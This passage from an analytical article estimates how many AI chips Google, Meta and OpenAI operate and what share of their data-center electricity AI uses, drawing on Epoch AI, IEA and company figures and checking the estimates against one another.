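With sourced values, power per chip replaces the AI share as the largest source of uncertainty. The assumed 1.0 to 1.5 kW suits a fleet of H100s or Ironwoods, but Google also runs large numbers of smaller TPUs, which use less power. Its true chip count is therefore probably well above the middle of the 0.9 to 2.7 million range.

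A raw count of such different chips isn't very informative anyway. The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt varies less than twofold, while power per chip varies fourteenfold. On Epoch's figures, a megawatt of rated power for computing equipment supports about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, 750 if they are Trainium2s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. Google's recent TPUs average about 1,010.

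H100-equivalents can mislead because they rely on each chip's rated peak speed. TPU v6e has twice the peak speed of v5p, at 918 trillion operations a second against 459 trillion. But the electricity use per operation that Schneider and colleagues measured implies that both chips performed about 0.3 × 10^18 operations an hour in practice, roughly a fifth of v5p's peak and a tenth of v6e's. An outsider who used the ratings would count one v6e as two v5ps, although a chip of either type was doing about the same amount of work.

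### Why computing grows faster than electricity

In Google's fleet measurements, a TPU v4i, which went into production in 2020, used 2.53 kWh for 10^18 operations. A v6e from 2024 used 0.86 kWh, about a third as much.

Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood improves on v5p by even more, with emissions from its electricity about 3.7 times lower per operation. The comparison uses the same emissions per kilowatt-hour for both chips, so the gain comes from using less electricity.

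The specifications suggest a larger gain, 5.6 times the peak performance per rated watt. That figure is based on 8-bit numbers, which Ironwood processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while the comparison uses the same v5p speed for both. With 16-bit numbers alone, the gain would be about 2.8 times. The measured gain of 3.7 times falls between these figures, as one would expect from a mix of work in both formats.

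Suppose a company has 1 GW of v5p chips and adds 0.38 GW of Ironwood. Its electricity use rises by 38%, but its computing rises by about 140%, because the new chips do as much work as 1.4 GW of the old ones. If it instead replaced the original gigawatt with Ironwood, it would have 3.7 times as much computing with the same electricity use.

A fleet's average efficiency improves more slowly than that of its newest chips because older machines stay in service for years. Vahdat and colleagues estimate that Google's data centers did more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as five years before, a gain of about 43% a year. If that pace continued in 2025, when Google's electricity use rose by 37% to 39%, its computing roughly doubled. AI computing grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 3.7-fold that year, and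 that the worldwide stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Electricity use per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit World's coverage of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Much of that gain comes from better software, which lets the same chips complete more tasks. Better software increases how much an AI system can do with a megawatt, but not how many chips the megawatt can power.

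### How researchers build their estimates

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips mostly from the sellers' accounts. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips, and Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the custom-chip revenue to Google, or around $12 billion. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make, adds a profit margin of about 60% for Broadcom, and arrives at prices such as $4,100 for a v6e, $6,000 for a v5p and $12,000 for an Ironwood. Dividing the spending by prices of $4,100 to $6,000 suggests that Google bought 2 to 3 million TPUs in 2025, though the number would be lower if some were Ironwoods.

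Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among its customers using analysts' estimates, and uses the capital expenditure in the customers' filings only to check the split. Analysts had given Meta 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, but Epoch judged that Meta's capital expenditure was growing too fast for that share and raised it to about 13%.

These are some of the results for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

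| What Epoch estimated | Main corporate inputs | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | Broadcom and Nvidia revenue, Alphabet capex | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 |
| Google's chips in operation | The same, less an installation delay | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 |
| Chips Meta owns | Nvidia revenue, AMD sales estimates, Meta capex | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 |
| Computing OpenAI uses | OpenAI's disclosed power | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |

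Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the nearest published equivalent of the formula above. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch divided the power added each year by the power needed for each type of Nvidia chip on sale at the time. It allowed a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW included cooling and other overhead. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending came to 1.64 million, 6% lower than the estimate from power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

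Company disclosures provide a check on some of Epoch's other estimates. Epoch originally estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later announced. Its model gave 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million Nvidia had disclosed. The Nvidia estimate was probably closer because Nvidia reports its chip revenue every quarter, while Amazon had published little about Trainium. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the top of most of its intervals is about twice the bottom.

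The IEA estimates electricity use for whole data centers rather than chips. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' worldwide electricity use grew 17% that year, while use by "AI-focused" data centers grew 50%. These two rates limit how large the AI-focused share could be. If other data centers used no less electricity than in 2024, AI-focused ones accounted for at most 44% of the total in 2025. If the others grew by 10%, the share was about 22%. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that AI-focused use will triple by 2030 while the total roughly doubles, so the share would keep rising. However, the category classifies whole buildings, and ordinary data centers may also contain some AI servers.

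Chip sales suggest a similar share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the rated power of the world's AI chips at more than 10 GW. Epoch roughly doubles this figure, which covers the chips alone, to allow for servers and buildings. The resulting 20 GW is 36% of the 55 GW that data centers worldwide drew on average in 2025. The actual share was probably lower, because many of the chips arrived late in the year and few run at full power all the time.

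Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's equipment-based projection is that data centers will use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity in 2030. That range is proportionally somewhat narrower than the laboratory's earlier one for 2028, which Vahdat and colleagues give as 6.7% to 12%. Both projections cover all data centers and don't separate out AI's share.

### Checking Google three ways

Epoch's count of Google's chips doesn't use the company's electricity total, so each can be used to check the other. By that count, Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At about 1,010 per megawatt, their rated power was 3.4 GW, including servers. If the electricity use of Google's data centers grew steadily through the year, they were drawing about 5.7 GW by the end of it. Dividing by the PUE leaves 5.2 GW for computing equipment.

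If the AI chips ran at their full rated power, they would account for 65% of that 5.2 GW. Few chips do, because they spend time waiting for work, data or other chips. If we assume they draw 60% to 80% of rated power, the AI share is 39% to 52%. Also using the ends of Epoch's interval widens the range to 30% to 69%. This covers the 30% to 60% assumed earlier, but it is a weak test because only a very large error in either source would have made it fail.

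Growth during 2025 is a harder test, and it can also include an estimate based on capital spending. That estimate uses spending from mid-2024 to mid-2025, to allow about six months between payment and operation. It keeps the earlier assumptions about the share of Alphabet's spending that goes to AI and the company's cost per gigawatt.

| Evidence | Calculation | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
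| Spending | $67 billion × 75% ÷ $50 billion per GW | 1.0 GW of AI capacity (range 0.6–1.7) |
| Electricity | Rise in the draw of all computing equipment | 1.45 GW of actual draw |
| Chip sales | 2.46 million H100-equivalents ÷ 1,010 per MW | 2.4 GW of rated AI power |

The spending estimate is low mainly because it assumes a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, which reflects Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI puts Google's spending on TPUs in 2025 at $12 billion to $13 billion. Epoch's chip counts imply that this money bought about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at roughly $4,400 each, while an H100 sold for about $25,000. Using the $35 billion per gigawatt considered earlier for a company that designs its own chips raises the spending estimate to 1.4 GW. Its range would then extend most of the way to the chip-sales figure.

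Even then, agreement between the spending and chip sales estimates would be weaker evidence than it seems. One of Epoch's methods for estimating Google's TPU purchases assumed that they grew in line with Alphabet's capex, so an error in estimating how much of that capex went to AI could push both estimates in the same direction.

The gap between chip sales and electricity is more informative. If ordinary servers used at least as much power as before, the new AI chips added at most 1.45 GW, so they averaged at most 59% of their rated 2.4 GW. This is plausible, given how far below their peak speed Google's chips run. Schneider and colleagues note that the power draw of deployed TPU v4s can vary by 60%, depending on how Google uses them.

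Other factors could explain part of the gap. Google may have retired old servers to make room for AI, or its electricity use may have grown fastest at the end of the year, which an annual total would not show. Some of the chips that Epoch counts as operating may not have been installed yet. At the low end of Epoch's interval, 2.62 million, the new chips could have averaged 88% of rated power.

If the whole AI fleet averaged 59% of its rated power, it drew about 2.0 GW at the end of 2025, or 38% of the power used by Google's computing equipment. The low end of Epoch's interval gives 44% and the high end 35%. The share would be about 47% if Google's older chips provided only 700 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2024, because more of the AI power would already have been in use before 2025. The estimates are close together because the measured rise in electricity use limits them all. They suggest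 that an AI share of 35% to 47% is more likely than one near 60%. The range would be higher if ordinary servers' power use had fallen sharply.

We can do a rougher version of the check for Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had chips equivalent to 1.72 million H100s operating at the end of 2025. At Nvidia's average of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, those chips had a rated power of 1.8 GW. Meta's computing equipment was drawing about 3.1 GW by then, so if the chips ran at 60% to 80% of their rated power, AI would account for 36% to 48% of the total. Including the chips Meta designs itself, which Epoch's count leaves out, would raise the share slightly.
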